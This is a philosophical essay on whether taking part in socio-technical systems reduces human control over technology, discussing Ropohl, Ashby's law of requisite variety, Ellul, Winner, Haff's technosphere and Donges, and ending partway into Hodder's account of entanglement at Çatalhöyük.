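# Whether Being Part of Socio-Technical Systems Reduces Human Control over Technology

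## What a socio-technical system is, and what it means to control one

A socio-technical system combines people, machines and rules, and divides tasks between the people and the machines. In a factory, workers, robots and shift rosters together produce goods that none of them could produce alone. In a power grid, control-room staff, turbines, automatic switches and market rules keep electricity flowing. Road networks, hospitals and online platforms are also socio-technical systems, and most people in industrial countries encounter several on an ordinary day.

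Philosophers, sociologists and engineers disagree about how taking part in socio-technical systems affects human control over technology. Some hold that large technical systems escape human direction altogether, and others that people become trapped by their dependence on the things they make. Others argue that humans never had sole control and always shared it with their tools. Still others think control passes from some people to others, for example from workers to managers, or from users to the company that runs a platform. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it arises because writers use "socio-technical system" and "control" to mean different things.

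### Where the term came from

The term comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, which studies groups and organisations. Eric Trist, one of its founding members, dated the idea to 1949 in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), when the institute began its studies of British coal mines. In 1950 he proposed treating work organisations as socio-technical systems, not just social ones, and in 1960 he and his colleague Fred Emery published a paper titled "Socio-technical systems". Trist saw people and equipment as the two substantive factors in every workplace, and argued that both output and workers' satisfaction depend on how well they fit together. At the time, engineers usually designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require, and employers then tried to make up for the effects on workers with better conditions and friendlier supervision. The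 term was therefore introduced as part of an argument that technology does not dictate how people must work.

In 1959 Emery proposed reserving the term "socio-technical system" for organisations that depend directly on materials and equipment for what they produce. This excludes bodies concerned mainly with values, norms or power, even if they also use machines. Trist used the term more loosely, counting the mass media and the built environment as socio-technical phenomena although neither is an organisation. The German philosopher Günter Ropohl went further and used the idea to explain technology in general. The dispute about control needs this wide sense, because many of the systems that worry people, such as road traffic, have no single organisation in charge.

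### Ropohl's model

Ropohl, in *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems* (1999), starts from the action system, his term for anything that acts, whether a person, an organisation or a whole society. To act is to turn a starting situation into a final one according to goals set beforehand. Every action system needs three functions to do this. An execution function transforms matter and energy, an information function coordinates that work and handles communication, and a goal-setting function supplies the guidelines that the other two follow.

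He then brings in a principle from general systems theory, the study of what systems of all kinds have in common. The principle, which he calls equifunctionality, is that different structures can perform the same function. For example, legs and an engine can both move a person across town. A technical device can therefore take over much of what a human does within an action system. Societies already divide work among trades and professions, and Ropohl treats the split between humans and machines as another form of this division of labour. An action system that relies on both humans and devices to perform its functions is a socio-technical system.

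A commuter who walked to work two centuries ago performed all the functions herself. Her legs moved her, her eyes and memory found the way, and she decided where to go. When a commuter drives to her office today, the engine and wheels supply nearly all of the execution, and a navigation app supplies part of the information by picking a route and warning of delays. She still steers, and the goal of being at her desk by nine is still hers.

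In Ropohl's model, machines can take over any function except setting goals. He says "of course" but gives no argument for this exception, and some recent writers on AI no longer take it for granted. Even if the exception holds, the model leaves open which human sets the goals. Ropohl's example is the pocket calculator, which lets people find square roots without having learnt how to work them out. The user gains an ability that other people had and built into the device, and those people's goals may come with it. An app that ranks routes by travel time reflects its makers' idea of a good journey, and a commuter who would prefer a quiet road has to work against it. Ropohl calls this alienation. He thinks it follows from dividing work between humans and machines, whoever owns the machines, and that a better understanding of technology can relieve it but never abolish it.

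### What counts as being in control

Ropohl's model describes who does what, but it doesn't settle whether anybody controls the result. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about losing control seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal here is a desired state of the world, or a set of states any of which would be acceptable.

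Each condition rules something out. Nobody controls faster-than-light travel, because it is physically impossible. Someone who wins a fair lottery does not control the draw, because nobody can win one reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does.

The definition also shifts attention from the device to the outcome. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. By the same reasoning, a commuter who drives flawlessly but arrives late has not controlled the outcome she cared about, while a train passenger who does no steering but arrives on time may well have. Much of the argument about technology and control depends on this distinction, because people can give up control over a machine's movements and keep, or even gain, control over what they wanted the machine for.

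Chin and colleagues separate the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach that goal. An entity can be a person, a company or something as loose as a research community, and it can be part of its own system, as a teacher is part of the method she uses in class. To be in control, an entity must meet four requirements.

A controller must be able to set goals and to reset them when circumstances change. For example, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport may do best to book a later flight, because insisting on the original one would work against his larger goal of enjoying the holiday.

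To control something, a system must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A driver, for example, sees brake lights ahead, decides to slow down, presses the pedal and looks again. Rain on the windscreen can interfere with sensing, panic with deciding and worn brakes with intervening. Good decisions also require a model of the surroundings accurate enough to predict an intervention's immediate and later effects.

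The system must have requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to counter the disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year fails however powerful the heater is. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and only what it will do counts. If the owner has capped the heater's output to save fuel, the power above the cap does not help keep the room warm.

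Finally, the goals of the system's parts must align sufficiently with the goal of the whole. This requirement is the hardest to meet when the parts are people, because people have their own goals. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company and its truck drivers. The company sets routes and schedules, and the driver decides how to drive and unload. Since the company cannot operate the driver like a machine, it relies on rules and bonuses. A driver's wish to learn the guitar in the evenings does not affect the company. But if he takes the truck across the state line and keeps the cargo, he is in control of his own goals and the company has lost control of its delivery, although no device has failed.

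There is a trade-off between variety and alignment. Drivers with wide discretion can cope with more surprises, but they also have more room to pursue aims that are not the company's. Tight rules do the reverse. Chin and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which an institution has to give up some control lower down to keep control of its larger aims. A manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers will probably not get the discovery she hired them to make. So delegating does not by itself show that a person has less control.

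Some social theorists would reject this approach. Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 paper Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only disturb a social system and never command it, so control over politics or public debate is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternative these critics recommend, which is to watch how a system works and then shape its conditions, comes very close to their own definition of control. The reply is fair. It would be odd to deny that a shepherd with a dog controls his flock, since he moves it where he wants without directing each sheep. But the reply depends on a definition of control that doesn't require total command, as Chin and colleagues openly accept. They argue that absolute control is impossible for anyone, because no goal is certain, any loop can fail, no system has a response to everything, and anyone who relies on other people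 gives them some power.

The definition is weaker where Chin and colleagues let what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the entity and its context. Someone who limits her goals to what the available technology offers will then reach them quite reliably and count as being in control. Chin and colleagues' emphasis on higher-level goals helps somewhat, since a limited goal can conflict with a higher-level one, but it does not help if the higher-level goals have changed as well.

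### Ashby's arithmetic

The requirement of variety allows an exact calculation. It comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents regulation as a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table, then R sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. R's goal is an outcome within some acceptable set.

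Ashby keeps the game from being too easy by requiring that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so each response gives a different outcome against each disturbance. Here is such a table with eight disturbances and two responses.

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | b | f |
| 3 | c | g |
| 4 | d | h |
| 5 | e | a |
| 6 | f | b |
| 7 | g | c |
| 8 | h | d |

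If R always gives response A, all eight outcomes occur, and D in effect determines which one. R does better by using A against disturbances 1 to 4 and B against 5 to 8, which limits the outcomes to a, b, c and d. No strategy can produce fewer than four outcomes, in this table or any other of its size that obeys the restriction. An outcome appears at most once in each column, so with two columns it can result from at most two disturbances, and eight disturbances require at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 outcomes. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r/c* outcomes. Ashby usually wrote this with logarithms, so that the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. In bits, that is 3 − 1 = 2, which means four outcomes.

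Whether R is in control depends on the goal. If a, b, c and d are all acceptable, R always succeeds. If only a is acceptable, R can produce it against disturbances 1 and 5 but not against the other six. With four responses, the minimum number of outcomes would fall to two, and with eight, to one. But *r/c* is only a lower bound, and R can reach it only if the table is favourable.

Ashby also dealt with cases in which the restriction does not hold. If every outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to *r*/(*kc*), so eight disturbances and two responses with *k* = 2 leave at least two outcomes. The physical set-up absorbs part of the disturbance before anyone responds, as a tortoise's shell absorbs blows and a car's suspension absorbs the shock of potholes. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, point out that a popular version of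 Ashby's law ignores this buffering and so wrongly holds that a controller always needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. An operator, a person who runs or supervises a machine from inside the system, may likewise face far more disturbances than she has responses and still be in control, if good engineering absorbs the difference.

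Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a statement about what can fit into a rectangular table, and applying it to a real system requires counting the system's disturbances and responses. This is feasible for a thermostat, but there is no agreed list to count for an economy or a city's traffic, so there the law works better as a check on large claims than as a measurement. Ashby used it that way when he considered the common belief that Hitler's control over Germany was total. He wrote that, by the law, Hitler's power of regulation was that of one man and no more, and he left it to the future to test whether this was true. Ashby's remark leaves out the alignment that Chin and colleagues require. A ruler or chief executive can command more variety than one person has only through other people, and only so far as their goals agree with his.

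Ashby also distinguishes the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, which achieves it, and shows that perfect regulation gives the controller complete control over the outcome. A car's cruise control, for example, holds the driver's chosen speed against hills and headwinds more reliably than she did with the pedal. But if a fleet manager chooses the setting, the same mechanism gives the manager control of the speed and leaves the driver with less. Regulation by machine can therefore strengthen control, but only for whoever sets the target.

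### Three levels

Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For technology, it helps to distinguish control of the device a person is using, of the larger system it belongs to, and of the direction in which technology develops. The commuter's control differs at each of these levels.

Ashby remarks that a driver who controls her car well on a winding lane turns the wheel constantly to keep the car's distance from the verge nearly constant. When the back wheels skid, the tail can slide left or right, and she can turn the wheel either way. With two possible disturbances and two possible responses, the minimum number of outcomes is one, so a skilled driver can hope to straighten the car whichever way it slides.

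She does not control the road network. Whether she reaches her desk by nine depends on signal timings, roadworks and several thousand other drivers, none of which she can change by steering her car. Suppose eight kinds of delay can occur on a given morning, and she can take either the ring road or the back road. If each delay produces a different arrival time on either road, then by Ashby's arithmetic she will have at least four possible arrival times, however well she chooses. All four may be fine if her employer lets staff start whenever they like between eight and ten, but several will make her late if her shift begins at nine sharp. The traffic authority has more control than she does, because it can retime signals, close lanes or charge tolls. But its control is also partial, because it steers no cars and influences drivers through rules and incentives, much as the delivery company does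 with its own drivers.

She can't easily stop driving, either. If builders put up her suburb on the assumption that every household would own a car, and the bus company later withdrew its service, no decision she can make this year will bring work, shops and school within walking distance. Her difficulty comes from decisions about which kinds of transport to build, improve or abandon, most of which other people made before she moved in. Control at this level is hard even for governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes David Collingridge's "dilemma of control" (1980). Early in a technology's development, a society has more power over the outcome but little ability to predict it. Later the society understands the consequences, but by then the technology is embedded in daily life and investors have a stake in it. A town council in 1905 could have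 kept cars out, but it could hardly have foreseen the suburbs. A century later the council can see what cars led to, but it now governs people whose suburbs were built around them.

We can infer little about a person's control at one level from their control at another. A tourist who misses his flight has lost control of a small goal but may still save the holiday. A commuter in a traffic jam has full control of her car but cannot get to work any faster. One observer could therefore describe her as handling a modern machine precisely, another as having little say over traffic, and both would be right.

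### Four questions for any claim about control

A claim that technology has or has not reduced human control means little without answers to four questions. The first is whose control is at issue. "People" may mean the commuter, the traffic authority, the car makers or humanity as a whole, and a change that reduces control for one of these can increase it for another. Sometimes no single person or group has control. Writers on responsibility describe a "problem of many hands", which arises when knowledge and control are spread among so many people that none of them ends up being blamed for the result.

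A claim about control should also state what is being controlled, and at what level. Control of a car's movements, of an arrival time and of the amount of traffic in a city are separate things, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others. For example, laboratory studies of operators mostly concern the device in hand, so they cannot settle whether a country could give up cars.

The remaining question is what a person's control is being compared with, and writers leave it unanswered more often than the others. Every arrangement falls short of absolute control, including life without machines. Unlike her ancestor who travelled on foot, the commuter can choose among employers thirty kilometres away, but she also depends on fuel, roads and strangers' driving. The result is different again if she is compared with a neighbour in a town with good trains, who can reach the same jobs and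 can also sell the car.

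## The view that technical systems escape human direction

The claim that technical systems escape human direction is about large systems and, above all, the course of technology as a whole. Few writers doubt that a driver can steer her car. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner used the title phrase for all claims that technology is out of human control. He found such claims among people who otherwise had little in common. The physicist Werner Heisenberg wrote that technical civilisation had spread far beyond human control, because countries with no inclination towards science had to take it up once others had succeeded with it. The biologist René Dubos thought that technology could not in theory escape human control, but that in practice it was following an essentially independent course. Winner called the idea bizarre, at least on the surface,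 and wanted to know why so many sensible people believed it.

### Ellul: technique as a law to itself

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the idea its most sweeping form. His term *la technique* covers machines and also every method, in any field of human activity, that people have worked out rationally and that is as efficient as the stage of development allows. Filing systems and training courses for salesmen are both techniques in this sense.

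Ellul claimed that technique had become autonomous and followed its own laws. His argument rests on what happens when people choose methods for their efficiency, and it doesn't require technique to be a living thing. Once people find that one way of doing a job is faster and cheaper than another, the comparison determines the choice, and anyone who prefers the other way out of taste or tradition is at a disadvantage. Winner identifies competition as the means of enforcement in Ellul's account. A person can refuse to become the efficient type that a technical society rewards, but he will do worse whenever he competes with someone who fits the type, throughout the culture as well as in business.

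Technical solutions also create problems that require further technical solutions. *Technique and Control*, a book about Ellul's thought, illustrates this with the car. Mass motoring brought pollution, congestion and urban sprawl, and people responded with more technical innovations. Techniques also depend on one another, so changing one changes many others. The next step in technical development therefore follows mostly from earlier steps, regardless of what people want. In *The Technological System* (1980), Ellul concluded that technology "maps its own route".

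Ellul also held that people lose their own autonomy in the process. Winner quotes his remark that there "can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy" and explains that to be autonomous is to govern oneself and be subject to no external law. For technology, the expected external law is the human will. If technology is governed only by its own laws, the human will does not govern it, and in Ellul's view people lose exactly as much autonomy as technique gains.

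This inference has a gap, because people might fail to govern technology and still govern themselves, just as two neighbouring countries can both be self-governing when neither rules the other. To close the gap, Ellul needs the further claim that technique leaves people no area of life that is their own. He supported this claim with the idea of "human techniques", such as advertising, propaganda, counselling and organised entertainment, which shape what people want. One of his examples was "economic man", the simple producer and consumer of economic theory. Ellul thought that the pressure of economic life was turning real people into economic man at the same time as economists were beginning to notice how complicated people are.

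The claim that technique has changed everything about people is the weakest part of Ellul's case. He gave many illustrations, which Winner defends as signs of a very general, perhaps even total, process. But no number of cases in which technique has changed people can show that it has changed everything about them, and some of Ellul's own evidence suggests that it has not. *Technique and Control* reports that he thought workers who called themselves satisfied had adapted by going numb, but if technique had completely remade these workers, they would have had no dissatisfaction to numb. It also reports that he doubted everyone would be able to adapt.

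Ellul also tended to play down the governments and firms that pay for innovation, as *Technique and Control* acknowledges. The Allied armies' need for artillery calculations drove the early development of the computer. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein found that church, state, merchants and scholars all used the printing press to pursue their own goals. *Technique and Control* gives the social-media algorithm as a modern example of self-perpetuating technique, because it keeps adjusting itself to whatever holds users' attention. But somebody programmed it to maximise clicks or viewing time. In Ashby's terms, the algorithm is a regulator, and whoever chose that target is the controller.

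An efficient method is a way of reaching a goal, and someone must have that goal. Ellul's argument therefore works only if technique can supply goals as well as methods, and Winner's theory is largely an attempt to explain how it could.

### Winner: a symptom in need of a diagnosis

Winner took the term "autonomous" from Ellul but used it differently. He calls the idea a symptom of stress in modern thought and proposes to work from it towards a reasonable diagnosis. He ascribes no will to machines. The complaint that technology is out of control interests him because it shows that people expected to control it. He lists three assumptions behind that expectation: that people know best what they have made, that they have firm control over it, and that tools are neutral, so any good or harm depends on the user.

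Winner argues that none of these assumptions holds completely under modern conditions. For example, technical knowledge is now so specialised that most people cannot repair the things they use every day, and an expert who can repair one of them knows little about the rest. He also notes that Western writers on technology have nearly always pictured control as mastery, the one-way command of a master over a slave, and have made no use of other political ideas about power, such as membership, participation and consent. This observation weakens some of the evidence for autonomous technology, including Winner's own, because people who expect mastery will report a loss of control whenever they get anything less.

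In *Utopia and Its Enemies*, the political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the notion that machines would develop a volition of their own and change places with their makers, which he attributed to a stale fear and hatred of the machine. Winner concedes most of this, and most of the economist Seymour Melman's objection that people can be captives only of other people. He calls his own approach one-sided and admits that belief in autonomous technology has sometimes gone along with antimodern and even fascist philosophies. He defends his approach only as a way of raising questions that people usually overlook when they discuss politics and technology. Kateb therefore refuted a claim that Winner does not make, although his objection does count against anyone who believes that machines literally have purposes.

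Winner's own claim is that many of the interesting questions about a system are settled before anyone uses it, as its designers and builders reshape tasks, people and surroundings to fit it. He compares asking afterwards whether somebody used the system well or badly to asking who is at bat after the game is over. The later chapters of the book extend the argument with three ideas, each describing a way a system with no will of its own can depart from what people wanted of it.

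The first is reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to suit the technical means available. People normally expect to choose a goal and then look for a means, but in large technical systems the means may come first and the goal may follow. Winner's remarks on political language give an example. In the 1930s, he writes, public figures who discussed unemployment, hunger or old age were apt to ask what obligations a society had to people in need. By the 1970s they tended to speak of a complex mechanism that had malfunctioned and needed new "incentive structures" and "policy tools". Nobody had argued that the obligations didn't exist, but the newer vocabulary left them out. This is only Winner's impression, since he did not count anything, and an official may well design an incentive because she believes that society has a duty to the unemployed. But if he is right, this is how technique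 could come to supply goals.

The technological imperative is the requirement that people who want what a technology offers also provide the conditions it needs to work. Winner takes one example from Ellul and the historian Sigfried Giedion, who observed that manufacturers had radically altered the qualities of bread to meet the needs of factory production. In a smaller example from his own life, an opinion researcher called to ask about his attitudes to the gas company, and Winner said he wasn't sure he had any. The researcher then read out statements, such as that the company's employees were prompt and courteous, and asked how strongly he agreed. Winner answered, and felt that he had created his attitudes on the spot. He did have strong views on the private ownership of utilities, and although nobody had set out to suppress them, the form had no place to record them. A survey of this kind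 works only if people give answers that can be added up, so respondents give such answers.

The last idea, the loss of agency, applies to complex systems in which each participant deals with a small segment, nobody has a view of the whole, and the result may match no one's intention. Winner's most disturbing example is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who in his memoirs offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner rejects the excuse but is interested in how willingly European and American readers accepted it. He thinks they did so because everyone had learned in the twentieth century what such a plea means. But Speer, who ran the arms economy, had far more agency than a clerk who worked in it, so the helplessness of people at the bottom of a system is not evidence that those at the top are helpless too.

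### Haff: people as parts of the technosphere

In two papers from 2013 and 2014, the American geologist Peter Haff, who taught at Duke University, described technology roughly as a geologist would describe an ocean, leaving out human intentions almost entirely. He called it the "technosphere", a word that The Tyee's *We Built Technosphere Now We Must Resist* (2024) traces to John Milsum, a Canadian control engineer who used it in the 1960s. Haff's technosphere is the network of technical systems, from power stations, farms and banks to governments and office memos, and people are among its parts. Like the biosphere, it spans the globe and takes in energy and materials to keep itself going.

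Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, grants that people were essential to creating this system, but holds that it now has "quasi-autonomous" dynamics, which he summarises in six rules. Electricity supply can illustrate all six rules.

1. By the rule of inaccessibility, large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts. An electricity company as a whole cannot make a customer do anything. It takes something on her own scale, such as a bill or an engineer at the door.
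2. By the rule of impotence, most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. A customer who turns off her lights makes no noticeable difference to the power stations. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, such as the head of the company.
3. By the rule of control, a person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than he has himself. On this view the grid can do far more things than any engineer in its control room can.
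4. By the rule of reciprocity, a person can interact directly only with systems of his own size. The customer can argue with a clerk but not with the company, and this helps to explain why influence in either direction has to go through intermediaries.
5. By the rule of performance, most people must do at least some tasks that support the technosphere's metabolism, meaning its intake and use of energy and materials. The customer pays her bill, and she probably has a job that uses electricity.
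6. By the rule of provision, the technosphere must give most people an environment in which they can survive and function. A grid that left its own workers without heat, water or food would soon have nobody to run it.

Under the last two rules, people keep the system running and the system keeps them alive in return. *The Rule of Performance*, a post on Haff's Duke University blog, compares a student with a red blood cell, a tiny component that supports an organ and, through it, the whole body. Haff knew that many readers would dislike this. In another post, *The Anthropocene illusion*, he attributes their resistance to a belief that humans have an elevated status in nature, which makes it hard to class them with hammers and washing machines.

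Haff concludes from the exchange that technology now carries people along with dynamics "from which they cannot simultaneously escape and survive" (quoted in organism-zero's *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere*). In support, he estimates that the Earth had perhaps 10 million people before technology and is now approaching 10 billion, so about 999 in every 1,000 owe their existence to technological systems.

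The estimate covers everything since prehistory, because Haff's account of the growth of technology includes Rome and dynastic China. The world had roughly a billion people in 1800, before railways and electric power. On that baseline, the share of people who depend on industrial systems is nearer nine in ten, still a very large share. But people's inability to survive without a system doesn't show that nobody can steer it. An airliner's pilot depends on the plane as completely as the passengers do. organism-zero quotes Haff himself as writing that humans can affect the technosphere's behaviour, but that it will tend to resist attempts to compromise its function.

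His rules also apply very widely, which weakens them as evidence. Haff (2018), in *Regulative and constitutive rules*, writes that such rules hold for all systems, including mobile phones, universities, military alliances and the technosphere. A medieval village, too, needed most of its inhabitants to do some work that supported it, and needed to keep most of them alive. Duke University's *What is a part?* defines a system as a set of entities whose joint action tends to keep that action going, which makes something very like the rule of performance true by definition. So performance and provision cannot show that modern technology has escaped human direction, because they hold equally for systems that people do direct.

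A contributor to Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* defends Haff's detached view with the example of a power cut. When part of the grid fails, a swarm of people and automatic devices immediately restores it, as if the grid repaired itself. That is a fair description from a distance, but the crews go out because customers want electricity and have paid for it, and the repair is a good example of successful regulation. The example therefore does not show that the technosphere is beyond control, and Haff needs the rule of control to show that.

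### Does the rule of control follow from Ashby's principle?

In *Technosphere*, a short handbook entry, Haff (2023) draws on Ashby to argue that the technosphere is effectively autonomous. He observes that it grew piecemeal, without an overall design, and has kept itself going for years although people do not understand its dynamics. To him, this suggests that it has more modes of behaviour than its would-be controllers know about or can regulate.

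Ashby's principle compares the number of disturbances with the number of responses and limits how far a regulator can reduce the number of different outcomes. Haff's 2014 rule instead compares the number of things a system can do with the number of things a person can do, and it doesn't mention outcomes. *The Value of being Unmanageable* (2024), an essay on variety and creativity, reads Ashby in a similar way, stating that effective control needs the same variety in the controlling system as in the controlled one. The essay also points out that the elements that might make up just five building materials can combine in more ways than any physical computer could work through. Yet a builder can choose a brick without matching that number, because the builder only needs one that is strong enough.

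Driving a car illustrates the difference between Haff's rule and Ashby's principle. Suppose a car has 1,000 possible internal states, a modest number for such a machine, and its driver has four responses, which are to steer left, steer right, accelerate or brake. By Haff's rule she cannot control the car, because 1,000 is more than four. Ashby's principle implies the same only if each state has a different effect on the road, in which case four responses leave at least 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 outcomes. But most of a car's internal states make no difference to where it goes. Suppose instead that the states fall into four groups of 250, in which the car drifts left, drifts right, runs too slowly or runs too fast. Each outcome then occurs 250 times in every column of Ashby's table, and the minimum number of outcomes is 1,000 ÷ (250 × 4) = 1. By responding correctly to each problem, she can keep the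 car in its lane and at the right speed without knowing which of the 1,000 states it is in.

Engineers do much of this grouping in advance. For example, a car engine's computer corrects the fuel mixture many times a second without the driver knowing. The rule of control therefore does not follow from Ashby's principle, and it is false in general, because people control machines with more internal states than they could ever match.

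A weaker version of this view may still be true of very large systems. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, define control as maintaining a goal by actively compensating for disturbances. By this definition, whether people control the technosphere depends on which goal is meant. Grid operators keep the lights on in a city nearly every day of the year. When the goal is to limit global warming, many more disturbances get through. Cheap coal, a change of government or a new source of demand for electricity can each push emissions up, and the responses have to come from some two hundred countries that do not share one target. Haff's 2023 version, which stresses what people have the means to regulate, may well be correct for goals like this. However, he counts neither the disturbances nor the means of responding to them, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

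The rule is also about "a human", and no single human has ever tried to control the technosphere. An organisation can respond in many more ways than any one of its members. Even everyone in the world acting together would not satisfy the rule, because Haff counts nearly all people as parts of the technosphere, and they can hardly have more behaviours than a whole that also includes the machines. By that standard, a crew could not control its own ship, because the ship and crew together can always do more than the crew alone.

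### Technical development as a social process

Ropohl rejects the idea that technology is autonomous, arguing that technical development is a social process. In his model, people and organisations set the goals, so new technology comes from inventors, investors, officials and customers pursuing their own aims. Their combined actions produce what looks like technology's own momentum.

This is a good answer to anyone who believes a non-human force drives technical change, but it does not show that anyone directs the result. A bank run is an entirely social process, yet every depositor in the queue may wish it weren't happening. The same is true of the competition Ellul describes and of the countries that, in Heisenberg's account, took up science because others had. In each case, people act for their own reasons and produce an outcome nobody chose. According to *Seminar Technosphere / Co-Evolution*,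 from the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, a cultural centre in Berlin, people control their individual actions by thinking, while institutions, which contain shared knowledge but cannot think, control collective actions. The people who take part do not necessarily realise what their collective action will lead to.

The most detailed answer to Haff comes from scientists who build computer models of the Earth. In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017) accept much of his account. They agree, for example, that past investment slows the move away from fossil fuels, since a rapid switch to renewable energy would make existing infrastructure worthless and its owners want to recover their investment. But they argue that Haff takes such constraints to an extreme and leaves little room for political or ethical choice at the scale of the planet.

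One of their arguments is that if Haff were right, efforts towards the United Nations' sustainable development goals would be futile, so his view is incompatible with a sustainability movement founded on humanitarian principles. This refutation is weak, because a goal may be unachievable however much people care about it. Haff makes this reply himself when he writes that attention to physical necessity helps to identify which goals are achievable.

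Donges and colleagues make a stronger argument when they point out that people think about their situation and act on their conclusions. Theories about society, unlike theories about ocean currents, can change what they describe, sometimes in ways that make the theories themselves true or false. A physical description of the technosphere that ignores this omits one of the things that determine how it develops.

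Donges and colleagues also question Haff's comparison of a single person with the entire technosphere. In their view, individuals influence governments, bureaucracies and other social institutions, which in turn influence large technical systems. They call the institutions' capacity macro-agency, meaning the collective ability to govern, influence and transform technology on a large scale. It has no will of its own and arises entirely from people in networks. Donges and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to exercise, because past decisions and self-imposed rules bind institutions much more tightly than they bind individuals.

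The paper's main examples are the worldwide ban on CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power. In both cases a collective decision prevailed over an established technology with money behind it, so a theory on which this can't happen is wrong. But both cases were favourable ones. Manufacturers could put other chemicals into refrigerators, and Germany gave up only one way of generating electricity. The cases therefore show that people can remove a component from a large system, but not that people can change the direction in which the whole system develops. The paper's other examples, such as plans to cut emissions after the Paris agreement of 2015 and the campaign to withdraw investment from fossil fuels, were still largely intentions when it appeared.

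Haff could answer that a ban on CFCs is itself the work of the technosphere, because he counts governments, bureaucracies and legal documents among its parts. But then nothing that people do together could count as human control, because the technosphere would explain a ban's success as well as its failure. Donges and colleagues avoid this problem by separating social structures, such as governments, from technological ones, such as the internet or the energy supply, although they admit that the line is not always easy to draw. They can then propose that each shapes the other over time, which they call coevolution. So far this is a framework rather than a finding. They propose computer models in which social and technical networks change together, and they leave the extent of human agency to be studied once researchers understand those networks better.

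### How much of the claim survives

*Does the technosphere exist?* (technosphere.blog, 2025) still describes the impression of human control as a "pre-scientific delusion". In practice, Haff and his critics are closer than that phrase suggests. Haff urges readers to abandon the idea of controlling an innovating technosphere, but a few lines earlier he proposes a compromise with it. People would support rising energy use, and in return the energy would go into fields such as medicine or removing carbon from the air. Gaian Systems accuses him of championing the technosphere's interests. A more basic difficulty is that people who could carry out this compromise would have set an attainable goal and changed a very large system to reach it. Chin and colleagues would call that control if people could do so reliably.

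The rule of impotence largely holds. Most people cannot change a power grid or a road network on their own, and Donges and colleagues don't claim that they can. They argue that people can do it through institutions, but institutions are slow and more open to some of the people who live under them than to others. The technological imperative also holds if it is stated as a conditional. Nobody has to have factory bread or opinion polls, but anyone who wants them has to accept what they require, and these requirements accumulate as a society adopts more technologies that depend on one another. Both points can be true even if technology has no laws of its own.

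Reverse adaptation is harder to assess, because people who have adjusted their goals to suit the available technology are still in control by Chin and colleagues' definition. Winner's evidence that this happens is weak. Better evidence would have to show what people wanted before a system existed and why they changed their minds, which they often have good reasons to do. A commuter who once wanted shops within walking distance and now asks only for a faster road has the same control over her journey whether she adjusted her wishes to her suburb or found out that she likes driving.

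## The view that people become trapped by the things they depend on

People can keep control of a thing and still become unable to give it up. The Stanford archaeologist Ian Hodder built a theory on this possibility. He developed much of it at Çatalhöyük, a settlement in central Turkey where people lived from about 7400 to 6000 BC and where he began digging in 1993. His main example is a mud wall, and the large technical systems that worried Ellul and Winner come into the theory only late.

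### Four relations and a double bind

The philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that the things of the world stabilise human life. Hodder's *Human-thing entanglement* (2011) argues that things look stable only to someone who watches them briefly. Over centuries walls collapse, tools break and supplies run out, so anyone who wants to go on using a thing has to keep working on it.

Hodder calls the ties that result "entanglement" and sorts them into four relations. Humans depend on things, things on other things, things on humans, and humans on other humans. Stanford News' *Trouble with decluttering?*, an interview with Hodder, uses the car as an example. A family relies on its car, and the car needs roads and thousands of parts from all over the world. The family therefore also relies on the people who make and assemble the parts and repair the roads. The four relations overlap, and Hodder's Chinese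 translator notes that by 2016 Hodder found two of them problematic, because relations between things always involve people and relations between people always involve things.

Hodder also distinguishes dependence, which is reliance that enables people to do something, from dependency, which is reliance that constrains them. A car can involve both, since it gets its owner to work but costs her part of what she earns there. Hodder thinks the two usually come together because of what he calls a double bind, in which people depend on things that depend on people. He admits that it would be an exaggeration to say that everything is always falling apart, but he argues that people have to work to prevent it.

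### The walls of Çatalhöyük

The plain around Çatalhöyük had little stone but plenty of clay, which the villagers used for their houses, ovens, figurines and cooking. The local clay was rich in smectite, a mineral that swells quickly when wet and shrinks a lot as it dries, even in a finished wall. James Mellaart, who excavated the site before Hodder, found walls leaning at "drunken angles". Hodder's own team has to use chemicals and grout to keep the excavated walls upright.

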